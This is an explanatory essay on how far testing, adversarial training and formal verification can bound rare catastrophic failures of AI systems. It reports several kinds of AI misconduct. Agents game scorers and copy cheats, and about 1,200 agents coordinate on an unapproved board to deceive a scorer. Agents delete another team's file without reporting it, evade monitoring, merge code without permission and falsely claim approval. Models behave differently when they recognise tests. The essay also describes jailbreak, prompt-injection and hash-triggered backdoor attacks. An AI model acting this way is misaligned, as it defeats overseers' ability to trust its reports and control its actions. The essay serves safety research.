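Copies of a learned system are easy to start, and about six million running in parallel could accumulate a billion hours in a week. Language models come much closer to such numbers than aircraft computers did. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts their use at billions of queries a day, while a typical evaluation set has hundreds or thousands. But running copies in parallel does not reduce the number of tests that the formula requires, and the tests have to differ. Ten thousand copies of a deterministic program given the same input count as only one test, because they all produce the same result.

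Test results also count for less when they tend to be the same. Suppose testers run 10,000 tests in 40 groups of 250, and all the tests in a group pass or fail together. Then the effective n is 40, and if no test fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 7 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent.

Groups like this form when AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software tools, can read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could cheat to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. One early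 cheat can therefore lead to dozens of failures, while a system can run for a long time without failures if no agent happens to cheat early.

Testers can restore independence by keeping the agents apart. But if the agents will share messages in real use, isolated tests measure a different system. Vaid found that agents that rarely cheated alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate do it. Isolation can also fail. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity benchmark in July 2026 exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

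Engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently, so that letting the versions vote would make the system more reliable. In the best-known test, Knight and Leveson gave 27 versions a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence would allow. Butler and Finelli show that, for very reliable programs, confirming independence takes about as long as directly testing the whole system, which assuming independence was supposed to make unnecessary. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours, independence implies that two will fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the true figure is once in 10 million hours, a hundred years of testing would still probably show no joint failure, and engineers who took this as proof of independence would overstate the system's reliability several hundred times.

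### Forecasting failures that have not yet occurred

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so one harmless answer to a query does not mean that the next will be harmless. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each query's elicitation probability, the chance that an answer to it shows the behaviour in question. They can estimate it by sampling many answers or, for a particular wording of the answer, calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word. Even when a test finds no failures, these measurements can distinguish a query with a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the behaviour from one with a one-in-a-billion chance, which a record of passes and failures cannot do.

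The forecast concerns the riskiest queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests a few standard shapes for the tail of a distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume one called the Gumbel. Under this assumption, −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. They convert each probability p to the score −log(−log p), plot the logarithm of the share of queries above each score, fit a straight line to the ten highest scores and extend it.

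For example, suppose that Q is 10^−6 at one query in 100 and 10^−4 at one in 1,000. If the exponent keeps shrinking by a third, as it did from 6 to 4, each time queries become ten times rarer, Q will be about 0.2 per cent at one query in 10,000, 1.7 per cent at one in 100,000 and 6.5 per cent at one in a million. A tester who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen no failures.

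They also use the same probabilities to forecast the chance of at least one bad answer among all the queries. If each of half a million queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one is more than 99 per cent.

For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, the main experiments used a model to generate 100,000 queries designed to extract instructions for making it. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings the share was 72 per cent, and the average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 per cent missed by a factor of roughly 3,000 or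 more on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average absolute error was below two percentage points.

Forecasts of how many queries would exceed a set risk were better, typically off by a factor of six or seven. A simpler method, which fitted a log-normal curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest ten, was off by factors of 2,000 to 11,000. In another experiment the team gave a model 100,000 different sets of background instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own weights elsewhere. The corresponding error there was a factor of about 11. A model's answers to such questions may not match what it does when it can act.

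These are good forecasts for the purpose, but they are not upper bounds. About a third of the forecasts of the highest risk were too low. The method gives no margin of error, and because it relies on ten queries, a different sample can shift the line a lot. The comparisons covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale, but Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of queries, where checking it is impractical.

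The fit also assumes that the rare failures belong to the same tail as the ten riskiest queries in the sample. A model might be harmless except when a prompt contains one particular phrase. If none of the sampled queries contains it, their elicitation probabilities don't show what the phrase would do, however well the line fits. Repeated sampling cannot detect the phrase, but a deliberate search might, and the Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate such risks from a model's internal workings.

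### Rates that testers measured in 2026

Many of the failures that testers now count are not rare. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating means tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The score is the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios, and the tracker covers 20 models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 per cent, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon had 8.0 per cent. Faisal reports 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8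 Flash.

The scenarios run in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times. Twenty-five scenarios with one variant each would make 125 runs. The actual number of runs must be higher, because no whole number of failures in 125 runs rounds to 4.1 per cent. But repeated runs of one scenario tend to end the same way, so they add less information than the same number of independent runs would. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. If that is a 95 per cent interval, it is about as wide as 140 independent runs would give.

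If Astra's 0.8 per cent rests on a similar amount of information, it is equivalent to one failure in 125 runs, with an exact 95 per cent interval of 0.02 to 4.4 per cent. At a million tasks a day, that is between 200 and 44,000 failures daily. The difference between Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be due to chance, but the evidence for Astra's lead over the two Claude models is much weaker. The average also gives every scenario equal weight, regardless of its share of the work people give to agents.

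Counts from real use avoid that last problem. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for Transluce, which makes tools for analysing agents, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of misrepresenting success each occurred in about 2 per cent of sessions. Some agents merged code into the main version of a project without permission, and some falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. If the sessions are independent, the sampling error is only about plus or minus 0.3 percentage points. But the sessions came from a public dataset and from Transluce's own work, and programmers elsewhere may use their agents differently.

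All these figures depend on noticing the failures. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to look for cheating in the full records of its own evaluations and compared the model's verdicts with cases that people had identified. Because the model could miss some cheating, the institute treats its rates as lower bounds. If a monitor catches a share s of failures, the rule of three becomes 3/(sn). A monitor that catches half of them therefore doubles the bound, so after 10,000 tests with no detected failures, there could still be up to 600 failures a day at a million daily uses. Testers can estimate s only from failures that somebody has already found, so it may be much lower for kinds of failure nobody has thought of.

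### When tests are unlike real use

The formulas also assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as real ones. Even small differences between them can greatly change a model's behaviour. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was told that its own chess ability was being evaluated. The model used a chess engine in all 20 games and never disclosed this in its final output. Hoang then added a short definition of "your own ability" as what the model can work out for itself. The model played five more games without using the engine and lost them all.

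Five clean games are weak evidence, since the exact 95 per cent upper bound on the cheating rate is 45 per cent. But cheating in 20 out of 20 games gives a lower bound of 86 per cent, so the definition clearly made a difference. A tester who tried only one of the two prompts would have been badly wrong about the other. The case shows how much a rate depends on what counts as a failure. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably treat them as part of its ability, in which case the first 20 games contained less cheating than it seemed.

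If a shift makes some inputs up to k times as likely, this bound must be multiplied by k, as must any other limit on a failure rate. After 10,000 clean tests, the bound would then be 300 × k failures a day. Testers know n but can usually only guess k, because users find new applications and attackers change their queries after seeing what works. Jones and colleagues left such shifts out of their study, assuming that test and real queries came from the same source.

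A model that can recognise a test causes a worse problem, because it may behave well only while testers are watching. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. Astra had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. It may really cheat less, but that rate alone cannot rule out that it was better at recognising the scenarios as tests.

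Suppose, as a bad case, that a model always behaves well when it thinks it may be in a test, and that it thinks so in 96 per cent of tests but never in real use. Then only 400 of 10,000 clean tests provide evidence about real use, and the bound rises from 0.03 to 0.75 per cent, or from 300 failures a day to 7,500. Testers cannot reliably pick out those 400, because a model may not write down what it suspects. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean tests can bound its failure rate in real use, because inputs it can recognise as real never occur in testing and so no finite k exists.

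The rule of three also assumes that test results are independent. This assumption fails if one learned tendency, to behave well under evaluation, accounts for all the clean results. In that case, 10,000 clean results are closer to a single observation repeated 10,000 times than to 10,000 separate chances for the system to go wrong.

The 96 per cent figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaves differently in use. A model can consider that a situation might be a test without believing it, and it might behave well both in tests and in use. It might also have the same suspicion during ordinary work, which would make the tests more representative than they look. To find out, researchers would have to vary how much a scenario looks like a test while keeping the task the same, and see whether the failure rate changes. Until they do, a low failure rate in a test that the model could recognise is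 weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere than of how it behaves in such tests.

Counting failures during real use avoids much of this, and it works well when people can survive the failures and repair the system afterwards. For a catastrophic failure, the count would start too late. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability among the queries a model receives in use, which can give warning before any harmful answer appears. The warning comes in time only if the risk climbs gradually from one query to the next, which it may not do if the model misbehaves only when one particular opportunity arises.

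## Searching for inputs that cause failure

A model that misbehaves only when one particular opportunity arises may pass millions of ordinary tests. Developers can search for inputs that make the model fail, train it on those inputs, and search again, a process called adversarial training. In much of the early work, researchers looked for changes to a picture that were too small for a person to notice but made an image classifier mislabel it. Researchers studying catastrophic failures allow any input, however unusual, but look for only one kind of behaviour.

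### Learning with catastrophes

In 2016 Christiano proposed a model of the problem called learning with catastrophes. An agent acts in a series of episodes, each of which yields a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript, the full record of what the agent observed and did. During training, the developers also have an oracle, a judge who can decide whether any given transcript is catastrophic. For a weak system, the oracle could be a quality analyst. The transcripts need not come from real events, so the agent can learn about disasters before it takes its first real action. An agent facing the "Heaven or Hell" problem cannot learn this way, which is why trial and error fails there.

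In real use there is no time to consult the oracle, and a single catastrophic transcript counts as failure. Christiano therefore judges a learning method by the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs. He compares that reward with what the best policy (a rule for choosing actions) that never makes a catastrophic decision could earn.

If the oracle could answer unlimited questions, developers could make any competent online learner safe. Before each real episode, they would run this hardening procedure:

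1. Run A in every possible environment and show each transcript to the oracle.
2. If the oracle marks one as catastrophic, train A on that transcript, scored at −1, and repeat step 1.
3. If the oracle marks none, let A start the real episode.

The loop ends because a competent learner can make only a limited number of mistakes. For example, suppose each episode is a single choice between two actions, and at least one of a million candidate policies never makes a catastrophic choice. As in online learning, a learner that follows the majority vote of the policies not yet ruled out will make at most 20 catastrophic choices.

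In general, each catastrophe found puts the learner at least one point behind a safe policy, which would have scored zero or more in the same environment. A learner with low regret cannot fall behind often. Christiano's limit on the number of catastrophes found is the time the learner needs to learn the best catastrophe-free policy, plus the number of real episodes. The real episodes are added because the learner may score up to one point more than the safe policy in each, and it can lose that point in step 2 without exceeding its regret bound.

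The search in step 1 makes the procedure impractical. If an episode contains 100 observations with ten possible values each, there are 10^100 sequences to try. Trying a billion a second would take 10^91 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

### What the oracle has to judge

The procedure also assumes that some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that this is a strong assumption. Suppose the environment can do anything a computer could simulate and the oracle judges only outcomes. Then for every outcome the oracle would call catastrophic, some environment produces it whatever the agent does. For example, a payment system might pay every invoice correctly while a fault at the bank empties the company's account. No policy is safe in that environment, so the hardening loop never ends.

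Shah saw two possible solutions. Developers could limit what the environment can do, but the guarantee would then cover only the environments they allowed. Alternatively, the oracle could judge the agent's actions as well as the outcome, including whether the agent could have known that they would lead to disaster. Christiano's own conditions are closer to the second solution. He would mark a transcript as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible enough that people had a right to expect it to cope. Shah noted that the training would then aim to make the system reliably corrigible, which is different from never letting a catastrophe happen. The guarantee would not cover disasters the agent could not have foreseen, such as a company being ruined by its bank.

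Judging decisions is also harder than judging outcomes. Anyone can see that an account is empty, but deciding whether a system should have foreseen this requires knowing what the system knew. Christiano accepts that a powerful system could take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a person. For such systems, he wants the oracle to be a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system being trained, and he hopes amplification can provide such a team.

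### An adversary in place of the exhaustive search

Christiano's practical substitute for step 1 is a game in which A chooses actions and a second learner, B, plays the environment by choosing what A observes. If the oracle marks the transcript as catastrophic, B wins, the transcript goes into A's training data with a reward of −1 and into B's with a reward of +1, and the count of games starts again. If B loses, it receives −1 and they play another game. A moves on to a real episode only after B has lost a set number of games in a row, in the hope that if B can no longer cause a catastrophe, the real world can't either. A company that hires a red team and trains its model on what the team finds is doing much the same thing, with people in place of B.

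Such a search could greatly reduce the number of tests needed. If B loses 3,000 games in a row while neither player changes, the rule of three limits its chance of winning to 0.1 per cent. As with any distribution shift, the limit for real use is k times that. A good adversary makes k very small by trying failing inputs far more often than they occur in real use. If B tries each of them at least a million times as often, 3,000 losses in a row limit the real failure rate to one in a billion. Testers using ordinary inputs would need three billion tests without a failure for the same limit. But if B never tries some failing input that can occur in real use, the 3,000 games provide no limit.

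Christiano illustrated why B will probably miss some failures. Suppose it takes 2^N seconds to find the Nth kind of failure. Finding the first N kinds then takes about 2^(N+1) seconds, so a day of searching finds 15 kinds and a thousand days find 25. Each thousandfold increase in effort adds about ten more, because 2^10 is 1,024. Now suppose the developers search for a thousand days, then release a million copies that each run for a thousand days. If real use turned up failures as efficiently as the search did, users would meet about 20 kinds that the developers had missed. Ordinary users would meet fewer because they aren't looking for failures, but attackers are. The doubling is an assumption, but experiments give some idea of how fast the difficulty grows.

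### Injuries in generated stories

In 2022, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research tried the method on a task that Christiano had proposed (*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*). A language model read three sentences of a story and had to write a fourth that introduced no new injury to any character, with an injury standing in for a catastrophe. The team trained a classifier to score each proposed sentence for injury, and the language model kept proposing sentences until one scored low enough. The system failed if the classifier let an injury through.

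Human contractors served as the oracle. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Ziegler told Filan that researchers with an automatic judge might be tempted to consult it far more often than anyone could consult people about a real catastrophe. Automatic attacks were also less useful without an automatic judge. A program can alter a passage until the classifier accepts it, but a person still has to confirm that the passage describes an injury. If another model could do that reliably, the team should have used that model as the classifier.

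The original classifier learned from 166,210 labelled passages based on fan fiction. Three rounds of attack then produced new training data. Contractors wrote 1,492 passages by hand, a language model's paraphrases added 12,514, and contractors using a software tool rewrote another 4,904. The team removed ordinary passages to keep the total the same, so any improvement came from the kind of data rather than the amount.

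Contractors working without the tool took 20 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 44 minutes to fool the hardened one. With the tool, they took 13 and 26 minutes. In Christiano's illustration, removing a single kind of failure doubles the search time. The tool also cancelled most of the gain from hardening, since contractors with the tool took only six minutes longer to fool the hardened classifier than contractors without it took to fool the original. Developers would need to double the search time about 12 more times before each success took tool-assisted attackers a working year of 2,000 hours, and later doublings may well be harder to achieve.

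Performance on ordinary passages didn't measurably change. In a fresh test set of 100,033 passages, 2,447 contained injuries, and the original and hardened classifiers each missed two of them. The 95 per cent upper bound on the miss rate is about 0.26 per cent in both cases, so even a test of this size could not show whether hardening had helped. The low rate was due in large part to a strict threshold, which made the classifiers reject about a quarter of harmless passages. Readers still found the filtered sentences about as good as unfiltered ones. Filan pointed out to Ziegler, though, that a story can continue in many equally good ways. Ziegler agreed, and guessed that a strict threshold would reduce quality more in tasks with fewer good answers.

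The remaining failures seemed milder. In a small sample, the worst passage that fooled the original classifier described the loss of a hand, while the worst that fooled the hardened one only implied that a character's father had already died. But Redwood's researchers, partly because they searched differently from the contractors, used the tool to find passages with direct injuries that still got past the hardened classifiers. The 26-minute figure therefore depends on the contractors' skill as well as the classifier's strength.

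Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" because the team had hoped for a far lower failure rate. He also regretted the broad definition of injury, which had filled the tests with ambiguous cases. He advised defining the true catastrophe narrowly and training the system to avoid a wider range of behaviour around it, so that a small error still leaves a margin of safety.

### Superhuman Go programs

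Learned systems can fail badly even in the board game Go, which should be an easier case. The rules decide who has won, so the oracle needs very little computation and makes no mistakes. An opponent has only a limited number of legal moves, and the best programs play far better than any person. Wang and colleagues reported in 2023 that an adversary they had trained beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in 97 per cent of games. The adversary lost to human amateurs, but its "cyclic" strategy exploited a weakness in KataGo's play.

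*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each one. The results depend on how much the Go program, KataGo, searches before each move. Search is measured in visits, and KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits.

In the simplest defence, KataGo's developer started a small fraction of the program's practice games, well under 1 per cent, from positions typical of known attacks. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then retrained that adversary against it, using 8 per cent of the computing power that had gone into the defence, and the retrained adversary won 92 per cent of games. Another adversary exploited a different kind of weakness and won 91 per cent of games at 512 visits. The developer added examples from two of the new attacks to KataGo's training, but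 a further adversary won 56 per cent of games against the updated program, even at 65,536 visits.

Another defence closely resembled Christiano's game. The program and an adversary took turns training against each other for nine rounds. With at least 16 visits, each version of the program usually beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. But the last adversary, trained with about a quarter of the program's computing power, still won 42 per cent of games against the final program at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also used less than 5 per cent of the program's computing power to train a separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions. It won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096. This training therefore gave the program some protection against attacks that used little computing power, provided that the program searched enough.

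For the third defence, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, hoping that a different design might not share the blind spot. The transformer lost 78 per cent of games to a retrained adversary at 65,536 visits. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5 per cent of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it.

In the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the program to resist them. This fits Christiano's analysis, in which learning from failures is manageable and finding them is the bottleneck. But the program learned less from each failure than Christiano assumes in his illustration. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the cyclic strategy, which a person can quickly learn to counter. The program learned to stop one variation after another but remained vulnerable to the next, so training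 on an example of a failure did not eliminate all failures of that kind.

These results are weaker evidence against the control guarantee than they may seem. A lost game of Go is a benign failure, and avoiding every loss takes great skill in every position. Christiano wants a much narrower property, which a system can satisfy with a safety margin that a Go player doesn't have. The experiments do show the danger of relying on past searches, though. Developers who stopped searching once their program beat every known adversary would have wrongly expected it to beat the next one, even though Go has a perfect oracle.

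### Language models in 2025 and 2026

In similar contests over language models, the failure is usually a harmful answer that developers have trained the model not to give. FAR.AI, the non-profit where Tseng worked, reports in its summary of a 2024 study in *All Publications* that adversarial training made language models significantly more robust, but increasing their size alone did not.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) describes a modern version of the game, in which an attacking language model and a defending one train against each other. Three standard attacks that adapt to their target succeeded 45 to 62 per cent of the time against the original model and 7 to 25 per cent of the time against the trained defender. The attacking model succeeded 56 per cent of the time against the original and 11 per cent against the defender. The training focused mainly on attacks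 written in readable language, and, as in the Redwood experiment, the defender did best against attacks like those used in training. The highest success rate against it, 25 per cent, came from another type of attack, against which a rival defence did slightly better.

AI agents face a further threat called prompt injection, in which a web page or document that an agent reads contains text meant to redirect it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested a trained defence on two small open models. Six adaptive attacks succeeded on average 2.92 per cent of the time on one model and 3.75 per cent on the other, compared with about 32 and 14 per cent without the defence. On the first model, successful attacks took a median of 19 rounds of refinement, compared with 11 against an earlier defence, although what counts as a round differs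 between attacks. Because an attacker can choose the method that works best, a worst-case guarantee should be based on the most effective attack rather than the average. That attack succeeded 7.5 per cent of the time on one model and 5 per cent on the other.

Training a defence on successful injections may not protect it against new ones. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for such defences, points out that an attacker always moves last and can search again for whatever the retrained defence still misses. The strongest defences in its tests restricted which sources an agent could use for the details of an action, rather than trying to recognise malicious text.

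An update to a model can undo earlier gains against known kinds of attack. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) measured success rates of 5.76 per cent against Claude Opus 4.8, 2.72 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and 8.19 per cent against its update, Fable 5.1. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the success rate of the cheapest type of attack rose from 0.42 to 7.63 per cent. The same update more than halved the model's exposure to one type of attack in a category of harm that its developers had specifically addressed, but this improvement did not carry over to all other attacks. Part of the overall rise came from the model refusing fewer requests, but that did not explain the rise for the cheapest attacks. In the study's campaigns of 50,000 attempts, attacks that did not adapt to the model succeeded at most 0.2 per cent of the time, so a developer who ran only those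 tests would have seen little cause for concern.

Some developers use separate classifiers to screen a model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports thousands of hours of red teaming against one such system, built by Anthropic. A grader compared each answer with a list of topics that a useful harmful answer would contain, and counted it as sufficient if it covered a minimum number of them. This resembles Ziegler's advice to define the failure narrowly, but the result depends on how well the list and the minimum capture real danger.

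*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version of the system, which was tested by a wider range of attackers. HackerOne, a company that organises security testing, supported the human red teaming, and British and American government institutes and FAR.AI also tested versions of the system. Using several groups makes sense, given that Redwood's researchers found failures its contractors had missed. But testing can still miss attacks that no group has thought of. In 2025 FAR.AI reported that a new attack succeeded 71 per cent of the time against layered filters that conventional attacks had never defeated.

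### What an unsuccessful search proves

Shah raised a more basic objection to adversarial training in response to Christiano's account of how worst-case guarantees might be possible. He found it plausible that an adversary with enough extra information could help produce a system that never fails catastrophically. But he thought it would be very hard for developers to produce such a system and know that they had. They would have to find every way the system could fail, since missing even one could lead to a catastrophe. They might therefore produce one without having a strong argument that they had done so.

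An unsuccessful search is stronger evidence that a system has no failure if the search was likely to find one that existed. Suppose that one in ten systems of some type has a catastrophic failure, and that a search has a 90 per cent chance of finding it. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the system has such a failure falls from 10 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. If the search had only a 50 per cent chance of finding it, the probability falls to about 5.3 per cent. Developers could estimate a search's success rate by planting failures in test systems and counting how many it finds. But people can plant only failures they have thought of, and the search may be worse at finding others. Repeating the search adds little if it misses the same kinds of failure each time.

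Some failures are practically impossible to find by trying inputs. Filan quotes an example from Ziegler and colleagues in which a model misbehaves only if the hash of its input starts with 80 zeros. A hash function turns any input into a string of bits that looks random. At a billion queries a day, such an input would turn up about once every three trillion years, which is too rare to expect in a large deployment, although Ziegler and colleagues suggested it could happen there. With 40 zeros, it would turn up about once every three years, but a tester who tried a million inputs a day without knowing the trigger would wait about 3,000 years on average.

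A model with hidden aims could also misbehave at random, and so rarely that tests would probably miss it. No particular input would then cause the failure, so searching for one would be little better than ordinary testing. Or, as Filan suggested, the model could steer events towards a situation that nobody had tested and misbehave there. Ziegler replied that the steering would itself be unacceptable and that the overseers should catch it then. Counting the steering as a failure is reasonable, but it requires another difficult judgement from the oracle.

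Christiano proposes to address the limits of search by giving the adversary more help than a real attacker would have. The adversary could examine the model's internal workings, which might reveal the hash trigger without finding a matching input. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, the adversary can describe a class of inputs instead of producing one. Developers could also train the adversary on earlier versions of the system, which fail more often and so provide more examples. Finally, the adversary could be more capable than the system it attacks.

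Some extra help does seem necessary. Ziegler doubted that an adversary built from the same model, with no new information, could reliably find the model's failures, since ordinary training could have used the same knowledge to remove them. Filan objected that such an adversary could still be useful if it directed human judges to doubtful cases, because their answers would be new information. Ziegler agreed, but Redwood had tried and failed to train a language model as an adversary.

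Help of this kind can greatly increase the share of failures that a search finds, which may be enough for a developer who needs only a low probability of catastrophe. Shah's point about knowledge still holds, because a stronger adversary that finds nothing may still have missed something. Christiano wrote that, however hard developers test, their adversary will realistically miss some failures, and he did not think the method could work on its own. A list of every possible input, with a check that the system behaves acceptably on each, would rule out failures, but compiling it would take as long as the exhaustive search. A mathematical proof can sometimes rule them out in far fewer steps.

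## Proofs that cover every input

A proof about a network can cover a region of inputs because it works with ranges of values instead of single values. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes the general method, formal verification. Engineers write a specification, a precise statement of acceptable behaviour, and use a program to search for a proof that the system meets it. The paper also applies the term to simulation methods that make only a best-effort search for violations, so a "formally verified" system does not always come with a proof.

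### Following a range through a network

A network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. A common type of unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU. Suppose one unit computes ReLU(2a − b), where a can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6 and b anything from 0.1 to 0.3. The sum is smallest when a is smallest and b is largest, at 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. It is largest when a is largest and b is smallest, at 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. The sum is always positive, so ReLU doesn't change it, and the output always lies in [0.5, 1.1].

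These two calculations cover infinitely many pairs of inputs. A verifier can repeat them for every unit, layer by layer, until it has a range for the network's final output. If no output in that range is a failure, the proof is complete. For an image classifier, the verifier computes a range for how far the correct label's score exceeds each other label's score. If all of these ranges lie above zero, the classifier labels every image in the region correctly.

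Ranges computed this way always contain the true values, but they become too wide as the network gets deeper. Suppose a second unit computes ReLU(2a), which lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and a unit in the next layer subtracts the first unit's output from the second's. The result is always b, which lies between 0.1 and 0.3. But the interval method treats the two units as unrelated, so it includes the case where the first outputs 1.1 and the second outputs 0.8, even though the first output requires a = 0.6 and the second requires a = 0.4. The computed range is −0.3 to 0.7, five times as wide as the true one. If the safety limit were 0.5, the network would be safe but the proof would fail. Ten layers that each widened the range fivefold would make it almost ten million times too wide.

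Better verifiers track a formula for each unit as well as a range. In the example, they would subtract 2a − b from 2a and get b exactly. A single linear formula can't be exact for units whose sum can be either positive or negative, because ReLU bends at zero. A verifier can enclose the bend between straight lines, which loosens the bounds, or treat the two signs as separate cases, which is exact. But 50 such units can produce 2^50 cases, about a million billion. Practical tools start with the loose bounds and split cases only where those bounds fail. Developers can also train a network so that its bounds stay tight, but this usually makes it less accurate.

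In 2017 Katz and colleagues used case splitting to prove properties of the neural networks in an experimental system for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network had 300 hidden units and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so engineers could write properties in terms of those inputs. By 2025 α,β-CROWN, the tool that won that year's international competition for network verifiers, could handle image networks with millions of weights. The usual property was still that small changes to a given input do not change the network's answer. Large language models can have hundreds of billions of weights, and most of what people want from them is much harder to express as a formula.

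### Certificates from random noise

Another method does not examine the network at all, so it works at any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed it in 2019 under the name randomized smoothing. The smoothed classifier takes an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ (sigma) to every pixel value, asks the network for a label, and repeats this many times. It then returns the most common label. Let pA be the probability of the most common label under this noise and pB the probability of the runner-up. No change to the image of length less than

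R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the smoothed classifier's answer. Length here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve.

The formula comes from considering the worst possible network. Moving the image a distance r moves the cloud of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. This lowers pA and raises pB the most if the boundaries between labels are flat and at right angles to the move. In that case Φ⁻¹(pA) falls and Φ⁻¹(pB) rises by r/σ each, and the two are equal when r = R.

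For example, if σ is 0.5, pA is 0.9 and pB is 0.1, the two converted values are 1.28 and −1.28, and R is 0.64. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. An attacker who spread a change of length 0.64 evenly over them could move each by only 0.0017, less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps on a normal screen. An attacker who changed a single value could move it by 0.64, almost two-thirds of the range from dark to bright.

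The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier, which is different from the original network and slower. Developers also have to estimate pA by sampling, so there is a small chance that the certificate is wrong. Like most interval proofs about images, the certificate also covers only inputs close to a single image.

### The specification problem

Christiano sees two difficulties for verification, complexity and specification. He doesn't think complexity clearly rules verification out, because developers can train a model to be easier to verify, and the property they need to certify is an easy one. Specification looks worse to him, because at first sight it seems to rule verification out and to be impossible to fix.

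The proofs about images avoid this difficulty because almost everyone agrees that a barely visible change to a picture should not change the network's label from "cat" to "lorry". Nobody has a comparable formula for "never works against its overseers". A network's inputs and outputs are numbers, and whether the command they encode is catastrophic can depend on facts that those numbers don't include. For example, the routine act of deleting a file may be disastrous if no copy exists.

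Even for ordinary programs, a specification can be wrong in ways that a proof will not reveal. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an AI tool that had to translate the deliberately false step "3^x = 5, so 3^(x+2) = 51" into formal language (the correct value is 45). The tool declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. A safety theorem could be empty in the same way. For example, "the system stops whenever its overseer objects" is true of a system that prevents its overseer from ever objecting.

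Such mistakes are common when AI models write the specifications. Tolmach and Klaus cite a benchmark in which leading models' formal descriptions of existing software scored nearly 100 per cent on syntax but about 46 per cent on agreement with the code. In another study, 89.5 per cent of an agent's formal statements of graduate-level mathematics passed the computer's basic checks, but only 60.5 per cent had the intended meaning. Review by a second model helps only partly. In a third study, AI judges missed a quarter of the bad specifications. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary, but the figures come from other researchers.

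### Christiano's ways round it

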